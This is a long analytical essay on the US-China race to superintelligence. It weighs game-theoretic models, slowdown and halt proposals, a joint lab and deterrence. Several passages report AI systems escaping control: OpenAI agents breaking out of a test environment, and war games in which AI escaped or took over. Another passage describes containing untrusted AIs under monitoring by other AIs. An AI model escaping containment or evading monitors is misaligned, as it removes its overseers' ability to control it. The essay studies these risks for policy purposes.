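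In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity fell by half in this example, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6. The formula partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a team with a big enough lead can be completely safe. But it also shows how dangerous a close race would be, and a rival that feels threatened will try to make the race close.

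The teams may be safer when they know less about their own and each other's capabilities. If the maximum capability is 2 and the two teams don't know even their own capabilities, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the formulas give a 33% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42%, and with five teams it is 67%. Teams that know they are level give up almost all their precautions to gain a small edge. A team that can't tell whether the race is close has less reason to think a small cut in precautions would decide it. But when teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

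In the model, the highest score always wins and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes both assumptions. It adds luck through a number called decisiveness. In its formula, a lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 10. If luck matters a lot, cutting safety improves the odds of winning so little that nobody does it. As decisiveness rises, the danger usually rises too.

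Luck also changes what happens when the teams learn each other's capabilities. They compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so making capabilities public is usually safer than keeping them private. During the Manhattan Project, for example, Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, but the Americans continued, partly because they didn't know how little progress Germany had made.

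Their other change lets the loser's carelessness contribute to a disaster. This makes the less capable team more careful, because its choices matter even if it loses. But each team bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own choices, and the race becomes more dangerous overall. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

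Nobody knows how decisive a lead in a race to superintelligence would be. An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of weeks into a victory, and in that case publishing each country's progress might encourage both to cut corners. If ideas leak and rivals catch up quickly, openness looks safer. In either case, as Armstrong and colleagues note, secrecy also makes trust harder to build, and countries that don't trust each other will find it harder to agree to stop racing.

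### When restraint can be stable

A simple game shows how trust affects the decision to race. Two countries each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. A country gets 10 points if it races alone, 6 if both hold back, 3 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Whether one or both race, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, which takes 20 points from each country. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of either country's real interests.

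A country that races alone wins with probability 1 − *p* and suffers a catastrophe with probability *p*. Its average result is therefore 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. The other results follow in the same way.

| What happens | Average result for the country | If *p* is 10% | If *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The country races and its rival holds back | 10 − 30*p* | 7 | 4 |
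| Both countries race | 3 − 23*p* | 0.7 | −1.6 |
| The country holds back and its rival races | −20*p* | −2 | −4 |

When the risk is 10%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 0.7 each, though they would have had 6 each if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Racing alone is worth less than joint restraint once *p* exceeds about 13%. At 20%, a country whose rival holds back gets 6 if it also holds back and 4 if it races, so joint restraint is stable. Joint racing is also stable, because a country whose rival races gets −1.6 by racing and −4 by holding back. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each country's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back.

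Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. AI that could defeat a great power would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, so people who expect a decisive advantage should also expect great harm from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. Some AI executives already describe similar preferences. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

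The higher the risk, the less a country needs to trust its rival. In the game, with *p* at 15%, a country should hold back only if it is at least 84% confident that its rival will too. The required confidence falls to 55% when *p* is 20%, and to 30% when *p* is 30%. This fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that an agreement can work without perfect checks if both sides consider racing dangerous enough.

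Fear of losing, by contrast, makes a country less willing to hold back. Suppose a country thinks being dominated by its rival would be as bad as a catastrophe, and therefore values losing at −20 instead of 0. If the other values stay the same and *p* is 20%, it now needs to be 90% confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Americans who fear a permanent dictatorship can therefore prefer joint restraint to winning and still refuse to take the first step.

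Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2, and holding back while the rival races 0. They lower joint racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt that it would bring a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then no better than joint restraint. But with these numbers, a country with any doubt about its rival should still race, since racing leaves it no worse off if the rival holds back and better off if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers not to put much weight on the exact values, and note that human extinction could be far worse than a rival's victory. Their case also depends on making the rival less likely to race, through cooperation or perhaps deterrence.

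The two-by-two game leaves out how countries react to each other during a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The risk of disaster begins when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may either race or pace themselves. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, partly because the leading firm can reduce the danger by pausing, at least until its rival catches up. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

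An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm suspects its rival might never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once monitoring is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again. Rivals may be more inclined to cut corners if they learn they are level, but quick and reliable news that one has stopped can lead the other to stop as well.

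### If the rival will race anyway

The main reply to all these arguments is that holding back is pointless if the rival will race regardless. America would still face the risk of a Chinese accident and would give up its own chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which fear of coming second keeps everyone racing, however large the catastrophe might be.

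The reply holds in the two-by-two game. If a country's rival is certain to race, the risk of catastrophe is *p* whether or not the country races too. Racing is then better by 3(1 − *p*), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. A worse catastrophe wouldn't change this, because the expected harm is the same for both choices. Racing can be better even when the rival isn't certain to race. With *p* at 20%, a country should race if it thinks its rival is more than about 45% likely to race and its own choice won't change that likelihood.

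Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They think holding back makes the rival substantially less likely to race. If they are right, treating the rival's choice as fixed exaggerates the case for racing.

The game also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team without competitors has no reason to cut its precautions, which suggests that a second racer adds danger. Suppose the risk is 20% when one country races. If the second country's entry raises it above about 30%, holding back is the better choice, even against a rival that is certain to race.

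Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might reason when it is less sure what its rival will do. In their example, America believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America doesn't. America considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so it would choose to build, even though it knows this could end in human extinction. It would choose not to build if an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

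## The case for a verified slowdown or halt

Every serious proposal for an agreement includes verification, a way for each country to check that the other is complying. The proposals differ over how tightly to restrict development. A slowdown would let companies keep developing frontier models at an agreed pace, while a halt would stop development above a set level.

Two groups have worked out detailed plans for a slowdown or halt. The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a slowdown that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, wants a halt that could last for decades. Both want America and China to lead the effort because those countries do most frontier AI development.

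### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, covers the next 14 years. The team published it in July 2026 and was still correcting it in September, according to Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that has followed the revisions. The team calls its strategy Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, America makes only good choices, while China and everyone else behave as the team thinks they really would. The team's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, had millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance, and ended with human extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

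In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and superintelligence is on course to arrive in 2030. In 2029 the new president offers China a deal. Nobody trains new models for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing chips into data centres that both can audit. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the team expects to find 98.5% of existing chips.

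In the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that the two countries raise together, and people everywhere can use the results. Development pauses again in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as good as the best human experts. Billions of copies then work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. By 2040, people trust the AIs enough to give them the last word on launching nuclear weapons, though human leaders still run their countries day to day. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says this last step could wait until 2100 if the AIs needed that long to be sure it was safe.

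Kokotajlo explained the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded that July. He thinks preventing an intelligence explosion matters most, and after that he wants "total research transparency". AI companies would publish their training methods and live logs of what their research data centres were doing. Customers' conversations and the models' weights would stay private. Rival companies and foreign governments could use the logs to spot a dangerous experiment almost at once, whereas monthly audits would leave a company four weeks to cheat. Rivals could also copy each other's methods, so no company or country would get far ahead.

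### Why not go slower?

Alexander's main reason for aiming to reach superintelligence within 14 years, despite the risks, is that treaties break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and the last treaty expired in 2026. If an AI agreement collapsed after 50 years without progress, the race would resume with the same problems unsolved.

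Alexander also worries about cheating. China might hide 1.5% of its chips and use them to train a military AI. The team calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then. Better chips and methods could also bring dangerous training within reach of a university laboratory, and inspectors could then no longer find every machine capable of it. A long delay would also leave the world exposed to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks these considerations allow a delay of decades, but not centuries.

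Kokotajlo adds that the open projects could speed up if they needed to stay ahead of a secret one. Countries that had stopped completely would have to worry that the secret project would eventually overtake them.

But a slowdown creates its own danger if companies keep building data centres. Suppose the two countries are a year away from superintelligence when they sign the deal in 2029. If it collapsed in 2033, they would have far more chips, and Kokotajlo thinks they might then be only a month away. Plan A therefore lets each country destroy the other's new data centres. One option is to use chips that stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them codes. Another is for America to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. Kokotajlo's team calls this mutually assured compute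 destruction.

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, doubts that a threat to destroy a rival's data centres would be credible, because a country that carried it out would expect to lose its own. For example, if that loss would hurt a tenth as much as being dominated, the country should act only if it saw more than a 10% chance that its rival's project would lead to domination. As the economy came to depend on AI, the loss would grow and the threat would become less credible. Kokotajlo concedes that a country might get away with a project that others considered only somewhat dangerous. He wants an attack to carry a heavy loss for the attacker, so that no country threatens one over a smaller dispute, such as a tariff.

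Davidson would let software improve and restrict new data centres instead. If the deal collapsed, countries would need time to build data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative", but he points out that an algorithm, unlike a computer, cannot be destroyed once it has been invented. He also expects new kinds of AI to be riskier than more copies of a familiar kind, because earlier safety methods might not work on them. Extra compute could make safer designs practical. A world with plenty of chips could use a model whose reasoning people could read, even if it needed ten times as much compute.

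### A treaty to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal as a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to submit their code and data for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limit would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the main limit, and the weights of many were public. Governments could hardly stop people from using these models, but they could try to stop large improvements to them.

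Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Anyone who owned a larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared, monitored facility. Few hobbyists would be affected, but the leading companies would have to stop making models of a size that was already common, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times the limit to train. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses, and they set the limits low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

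Limits on FLOP would not be enough on their own, because researchers keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. In recent years it has fallen by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without telling the inspectors. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

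The draft therefore bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. Developers of medium-sized models could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could track it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

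People could still use existing models under the treaty, and companies could keep their data centres as long as they accepted monitoring. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the 10²⁴ limit. America and China would supervise this body through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto.

Other countries would have to join too. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and powerful ones might win seats on the council. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and might face sanctions. Taiwan, the main chipmaker, could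 accept inspections without being a formal party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The halt has no end date. The proposal suggests lifting it after alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Even then, it suggests allowing only a single project under global monitoring.

| | Plan A | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
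| What stops | Intelligence explosions throughout, all new training for about six months in 2029, and development beyond top human experts from the mid-2030s | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from special exceptions, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| For how long | Until about 2040, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | As long as necessary, possibly decades |
| Who decides when to resume | Each government regulates its own companies, under pressure from the other | America and China together, each with a veto |
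| What America gives up and gains | Gives up secret methods and much of its lead in capability, but keeps more compute; gains time for safety and a view into Chinese projects | Gives up its technological lead; gains a veto over Chinese training |
| What China gives up and gains | Gives up secrecy and full control of new data centres; gains American methods and time to catch up | Gives up its own attempt to build frontier models; gains a veto over American training |
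| How the parties answer violations | Diplomatic pressure and, as a last resort, destruction of new data centres | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then action to disrupt the forbidden project |

The two plans differ most on AI that can do research as well as the best people. Plan A relies on it, because Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade without help. He thinks a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might solve it in a few years. If the AIs were not trustworthy, Plan A would hold them in data centres with connections too slow to copy out their weights, while AIs from other companies and countries monitored them.

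Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds such systems. They suspect that early versions could not solve alignment quickly, and that versions capable enough to do so would be too dangerous. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, supports their caution. Plan A's data centres would be far more secure, but the AIs inside would also be far more capable.

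The halt may already be harder to design than it was in November 2025. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of AI research itself, a treaty will have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. The acceleration Amodei described in September 2026 suggests AI may be close to that point.

The plans also take opposite approaches to sharing knowledge. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that publishing all research would help someone find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which inspecting large data centres could not prevent. The reader wanted to restrict such knowledge to researchers with security clearances. The AI Futures Project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such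 a method, each could use it in secret. Secrecy would slow the research, but it would also leave many fewer people who might notice a violation.

### Why each government might sign

Kokotajlo also makes an argument for security officials who are not convinced that AI could escape control. Like Katzke and Futerman, he warns that superintelligence could help someone seize power at home, which should worry an official who mainly wants American democracy to beat Chinese dictatorship. A slower, more open process would leave several companies with comparable AI, so no single person would control all of it. It would also give China less reason to start a war out of fear.

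These arguments are weakest for presidents and chief executives who expect to win, and the deal needs their consent. Kokotajlo admits that such people might be tempted to race, though he thinks the risk of losing the struggle or starting a world war should make them hesitate.

He doubts that China's leaders would sign today, because they probably do not take loss of control very seriously, and they think time is on their side. But an accident might make them take the risk more seriously, and a lasting American advantage in compute might convince them that time is not on their side. If they concluded that America was about to get superintelligence first, they would have good reason to accept a deal that let them catch up. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander makes the same point more bluntly, saying that China is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

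Kokotajlo guesses that America, as the leader, is less likely than China to want a deal, because it can tell itself that the race is going well. Evidence of a growing American lead would make China more willing to negotiate, but could make America less willing. Even if both countries wanted to sign, chip smuggling could complicate a deal, because Beijing could not account for chips it had lost track of.

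### A shared fear is not yet a bargain

The newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A avoids this problem instead of solving it. America and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who gets access to research and who sets the ceiling. Plan A attracts China by sharing American methods and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment, and better monitoring cannot help if one side dislikes the terms.

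A made-up example shows when a bargain is possible. Suppose the winner of the race gets 100 points and the loser gets nothing. There is a 20% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing, and if the race ends safely, America has a 75% chance of winning. Racing is worth 60 points to America and 20 to China, on average. A safe agreement would give them 100 points to share, so both would gain from any division that gave America more than 60 and China more than 20. But America would refuse an equal split, because 50 points is less than it expects from racing.

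Now suppose each country would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. Racing would then be worth only 40 points to America and nothing to China, and both would prefer a tie. So each government's choice depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, as well as how likely.

Friedman would add that countries cannot divide power as neatly as points. Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a better shared system that exposed their research, limited their armed forces and weakened the Communist Party's control. He thinks the paper mistakes this preference for ignorance.

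Kokotajlo replies that the principles matter more to him than the concessions. Anyone who thinks Plan A is too generous to China can propose a tougher version, and even his version lets America keep its lead in compute. This leaves room to negotiate, but it does not identify terms that both governments would accept.

Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out its side. American companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and the Senate has to approve treaties. China can direct its companies more easily, but it is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. In his view, Plan A would require America to control industry the way China does and China to be as open as America. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a government that really believed in superintelligence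 would probably take over the AI companies, which Plan A leaves in private hands.

Kokotajlo answers that governments can change course quickly when they are frightened. The Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, and they coordinated constantly even while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together in much the same way. The comparison makes a sudden deal easier to imagine, but it is less reassuring about the ten years that follow, because the wartime alliance broke up soon after the war.

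Friedman sharply criticises the plan to put data centres in Canada and Mongolia. He points out that both countries have interests of their own, as do Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have leverage over the supply of chips. He also warns that a rival could be tempted to strike first during a false alarm, because the data centres would be built to be easy to destroy, whereas nuclear forces are built to survive an attack. Kokotajlo is willing to choose other hosts and expects some country to volunteer in return for money and influence. The danger of a first strike is harder to answer, though kill switches would at least allow the data centres to be destroyed without bloodshed.

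Friedman is open to agreements with China, but he would begin with small steps such as hotlines, shared tests for the most dangerous capabilities and limited inspections of civilian data centres. He treats Plan A as a distant possibility. Scher and colleagues also propose to build up to their treaty in stages, starting with measures to create confidence and openness. But gradual diplomacy would work much better if AI were advancing more slowly. Kokotajlo sees an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before Plan A's deal even begins.

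### What would the delay cost?

Accelerationists want faster AI progress because they expect enormous benefits from it. Alexander expects the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen to object to Plan A on these grounds. He takes the objection seriously, writing that holding back technology has usually been a bad idea and can cause poverty and preventable deaths.

Alexander replies that Plan A would be slow only in comparison with an intelligence explosion. In the story, the economy grows so fast that countries agree to cap growth at one doubling per year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and a "citizen's dividend" supports the rest. It starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, after adjusting for falling prices. Alexander says that if Andreessen wants a cure for cancer by 2050, Plan A would provide one by 2035.

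This answer is most convincing to people who already expect AI to transform the world within a few years. Alexander says that if AI only produces some clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the choice hardly matters. But a treaty could still needlessly delay some useful inventions. The better defence is that losing some progress to a mistaken delay would be far less harmful than the catastrophe a mistaken race could cause.

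MIRI's halt would sacrifice more, because it would delay most of the promised growth. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean forgoing useful capabilities and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify this, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent far smaller disasters. In the 2023 survey, which they cite, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Someone who thought the risk was one in ten thousand would have much less reason to accept a halt of several decades.

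Another common fear is that limits on chips would require governments to watch everyone's computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten post, argues that ordinary devices are too weak to matter. The largest successful training run spread over many locations was only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used specialised AI chips. *Plan A* estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. This argument is convincing for now, but it would weaken if training needed much less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite this possibility as a reason to restrict research, so that governments never have to choose between watching home computers and allowing dangerous projects.

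Some proponents of a verified slowdown or halt acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. They consider the present path worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

### The alternatives and their odds

Plan A does not predict that governments will adopt it. According to 80,000 Hours, its authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if that happens. Together, these figures imply only a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Friedman reports a slightly lower range from the scenario itself, where individual authors put the chance of Plan A at 3–15%. He also reports their estimate of a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years.

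Kokotajlo worries most that regulators would approve a dangerous system because they thought it was safe. This is most likely in the first years, when they have the least experience. His second worry is that the deal would break down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI.

The scenario describes four other plans. Under Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", companies race through the intelligence explosion. Under Plan C, America uses its lead to work on safety, much as Amodei proposes, but this gives it only a few more months. Plan B adds sabotage and other measures to hold China back. In the scenario's stories for all three, negotiations fail because America will not let China check what America is doing. Plan S, for "shut it all down", stops AI development altogether. The AI Futures Project says Plan S "might even be better than Plan A", and Kokotajlo might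 switch to it if he became convinced that such agreements could last for decades.

His team has tested some of these ideas in about 100 war games. Players representing the two governments often agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after a system had escaped. About ten games began with both countries already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. Even so, in roughly two games a new American administration lifted the restrictions and AI took over. The games are useful for finding weak points, but they cannot show that real governments would sign an agreement, because the better results came from games that assumed both governments were already interested.

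Since publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo has come to think America should regulate its own companies first, then ask China to do the same. He largely agrees with Richard Ngo, one of his critics, that domestic concerns might shape AI policy more than rivalry with China. For example, the government could make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that about half currently goes to research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by 25–50%.

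Advocates of winning the race would object that this gives up America's lead. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese companies get many of their ideas from American ones, through public products, leaks, spying and distillation, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. He admits that China might catch up a little and that he has not worked out the idea in detail. The rule would still make an American offer more credible, because the president could point to limits that American companies were already obeying.

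## Building it jointly, or deterring the other side from building it

An agreement to slow down would require both countries to wait. Two other proposals are meant to remove the reason to race. America and China could build the most capable AI together and receive it at the same time. Or each country could threaten to disable any project that might let the other dominate it, so that neither would start one.

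### One laboratory for two countries

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries run the world's best AI laboratory together. A country that gives away a missile has one fewer, but anyone can copy an AI model at almost no cost. If the leading country always shared its best model, falling behind would not be dangerous. But the leader might cheat by sharing an inferior model and keeping a better one secret. With a joint laboratory, each country knows that its rival has nothing better, as long as no other laboratory overtakes the joint one.

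They think disarmament would sacrifice too much. Building fewer missiles frees money for hospitals, but giving up frontier AI also means losing new medicines and economic growth. This objection applies more strongly to MIRI's halt than to Plan A's slowdown.

The laboratory would start as a merger of one leading company from each country. Goldstein and Salib suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, which could become "OpenSeek". The laboratory would offer the highest pay to attract the best researchers from both countries. Both governments would put their AI investments into it, which would soon give it more compute than anyone else. It would make an American and a Chinese version of each new model, adapted to each country's politics and values. The two countries would also divide the compute for running models about equally, because a country that could run only a few copies would still be at its rival's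 mercy.

If America has ten times as much compute as China, as Alexander estimates, an equal split would require it to hand over almost half of its compute or wait for China to build more. Even then, the balance of power could shift, because one country might be quicker to put the same AI into its factories and weapons.

Goldstein and Salib do not say where the laboratory would be, which matters because the host country could seize the chips and model weights in a crisis. A neutral host would reduce that risk, but both countries would then depend on a third government, which was Friedman's complaint about Plan A's data centres. Two identical sites would protect each country against seizure by the other, but would also let either one quit the project and keep a full set of chips and weights.

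Goldstein and Salib worry very little about spying inside the joint laboratory. They argue that companies lose an advantage when ideas leak to competitors, but here both countries want to advance together, so "leaks are a feature". That makes sense for leaks between America and China, but the argument doesn't cover a researcher who passes the weights to Russia or to criminals. A laboratory with staff from two rival countries could be hard to guard.

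The plan relies on talent, money and compute to keep other projects behind, rather than on a ban or inspectors. This might work against a company starting from scratch, but a secret government project would begin with the joint laboratory's latest model and half the compute for running it. Once AI could do most AI research, that government could use its copies to develop a better model and share nothing. To rule this out, each country would have to know how the other was using its compute, so the laboratory would need much of the same checking as a slowdown.

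A joint laboratory would make caution easier, because it could delay a risky model without either country falling behind the other. But both owners would have to agree to the delay, and other American and Chinese companies would need to stay well behind the laboratory.

Few people involved in US-China talks are considering anything so ambitious. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) supports a dialogue about shared technical dangers but would exclude export controls and access to American models from it. A scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work on risks they clearly share.

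### The space station and the atomic bomb

The International Space Station is an example of former enemies building something together. The United States invited Russia to join the project in 1993, and crews have lived on the station since 2000. Russian engines helped keep it in orbit and American solar panels supplied much of its power, so neither country could easily operate it alone. The partnership survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

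A joint AI laboratory would be much easier to leave than the International Space Station. No partner could take the station with it, but either the United States or China could leave the laboratory with a copy of its latest model. The station's partners also built separate modules and could keep many of their designs private, while AI researchers would have to share theirs. Above all, nobody expected the station to decide which country would dominate the other. Russia joined after the Soviet Union collapsed, when its space programme badly needed money. China never joined and has built its own station. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China.

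The atomic bomb is a closer comparison, because it could shift the balance of power. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control the dangerous parts of atomic energy. America would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was developing its own bomb, wanted America to disarm first, and the plan failed. Rendall and colleagues expect an international monopoly on advanced AI to face some of the same obstacles.

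Rivals have had more success preventing accidents. In a China Daily essay, Daniel Castro, an American technology analyst, points to American scientists who worked with colleagues from the former Soviet Union on reactor safety and the security of nuclear material. They could do this without helping each other build better bombs.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on fear more than trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which a nuclear attack would have led to the attacker's own destruction. Their argument runs as follows:

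1. A country with the only superintelligence could dominate its rivals or lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival.
2. The rivals would not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would try to disable the project before it succeeded.
3. They would probably be able to, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide and protect.
4. Each government knows this, so it expects a bid for dominance to fail and perhaps to start a war.
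5. Both governments therefore hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments will end up in this standoff whether or not anyone recommends it, and they suggest ways to make it safer. Governments should discuss in advance which projects they would consider threatening, and respond to a violation with mild measures before severe ones. Governments should also build data centres far from cities and let each other confirm that ordinary AI services are harmless.

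The prediction depends on three things happening. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to topple its government or end its status as a great power. If China expected this, he sees a 60% chance that it would launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he sees a 60% chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These numbers are personal guesses, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step is fairly likely.

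*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is tempting. Let *D* be the damage from retaliation and *π* the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. Ignoring the cost of the strike itself, the prize must be worth more than *D*(1 − *π*)/*π*. If the strike has a 10% chance of working, the prize must be worth more than nine times the damage. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less tempting. In the paper's model of an AGI race, this deterrent is missing because the loser cannot retaliate.

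Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the rival acts before superintelligence exists, while it still has the means. But researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, pointed out that a country might as well bid for dominance, because if its rival destroys the project, the country is no worse off than if it had held back and given up the project itself.

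Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that tried would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research, and that if it refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended. They believe this would deter a government in practice, but they also argue that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a determined one. The second claim is easier to defend, though a delay helps only if the two countries use it to make AI safer or reach an agreement.

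### Could a rival see the bid in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, compute and data centres, when a better algorithm could matter just as much. Spies would find a new algorithm harder to detect than a data centre. DeepSeek's R1, a commercial model, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, and a secret military project would be harder to spot.

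Either country could overestimate or underestimate the other's progress. If China bought a lot of chips for a national cloud service, America might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. If China found a better training method and kept it quiet, America might do nothing until it was too late. More spying would help, but Arnold notes that a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often also steal its methods. Close surveillance could therefore speed up the race and make both countries more secretive.

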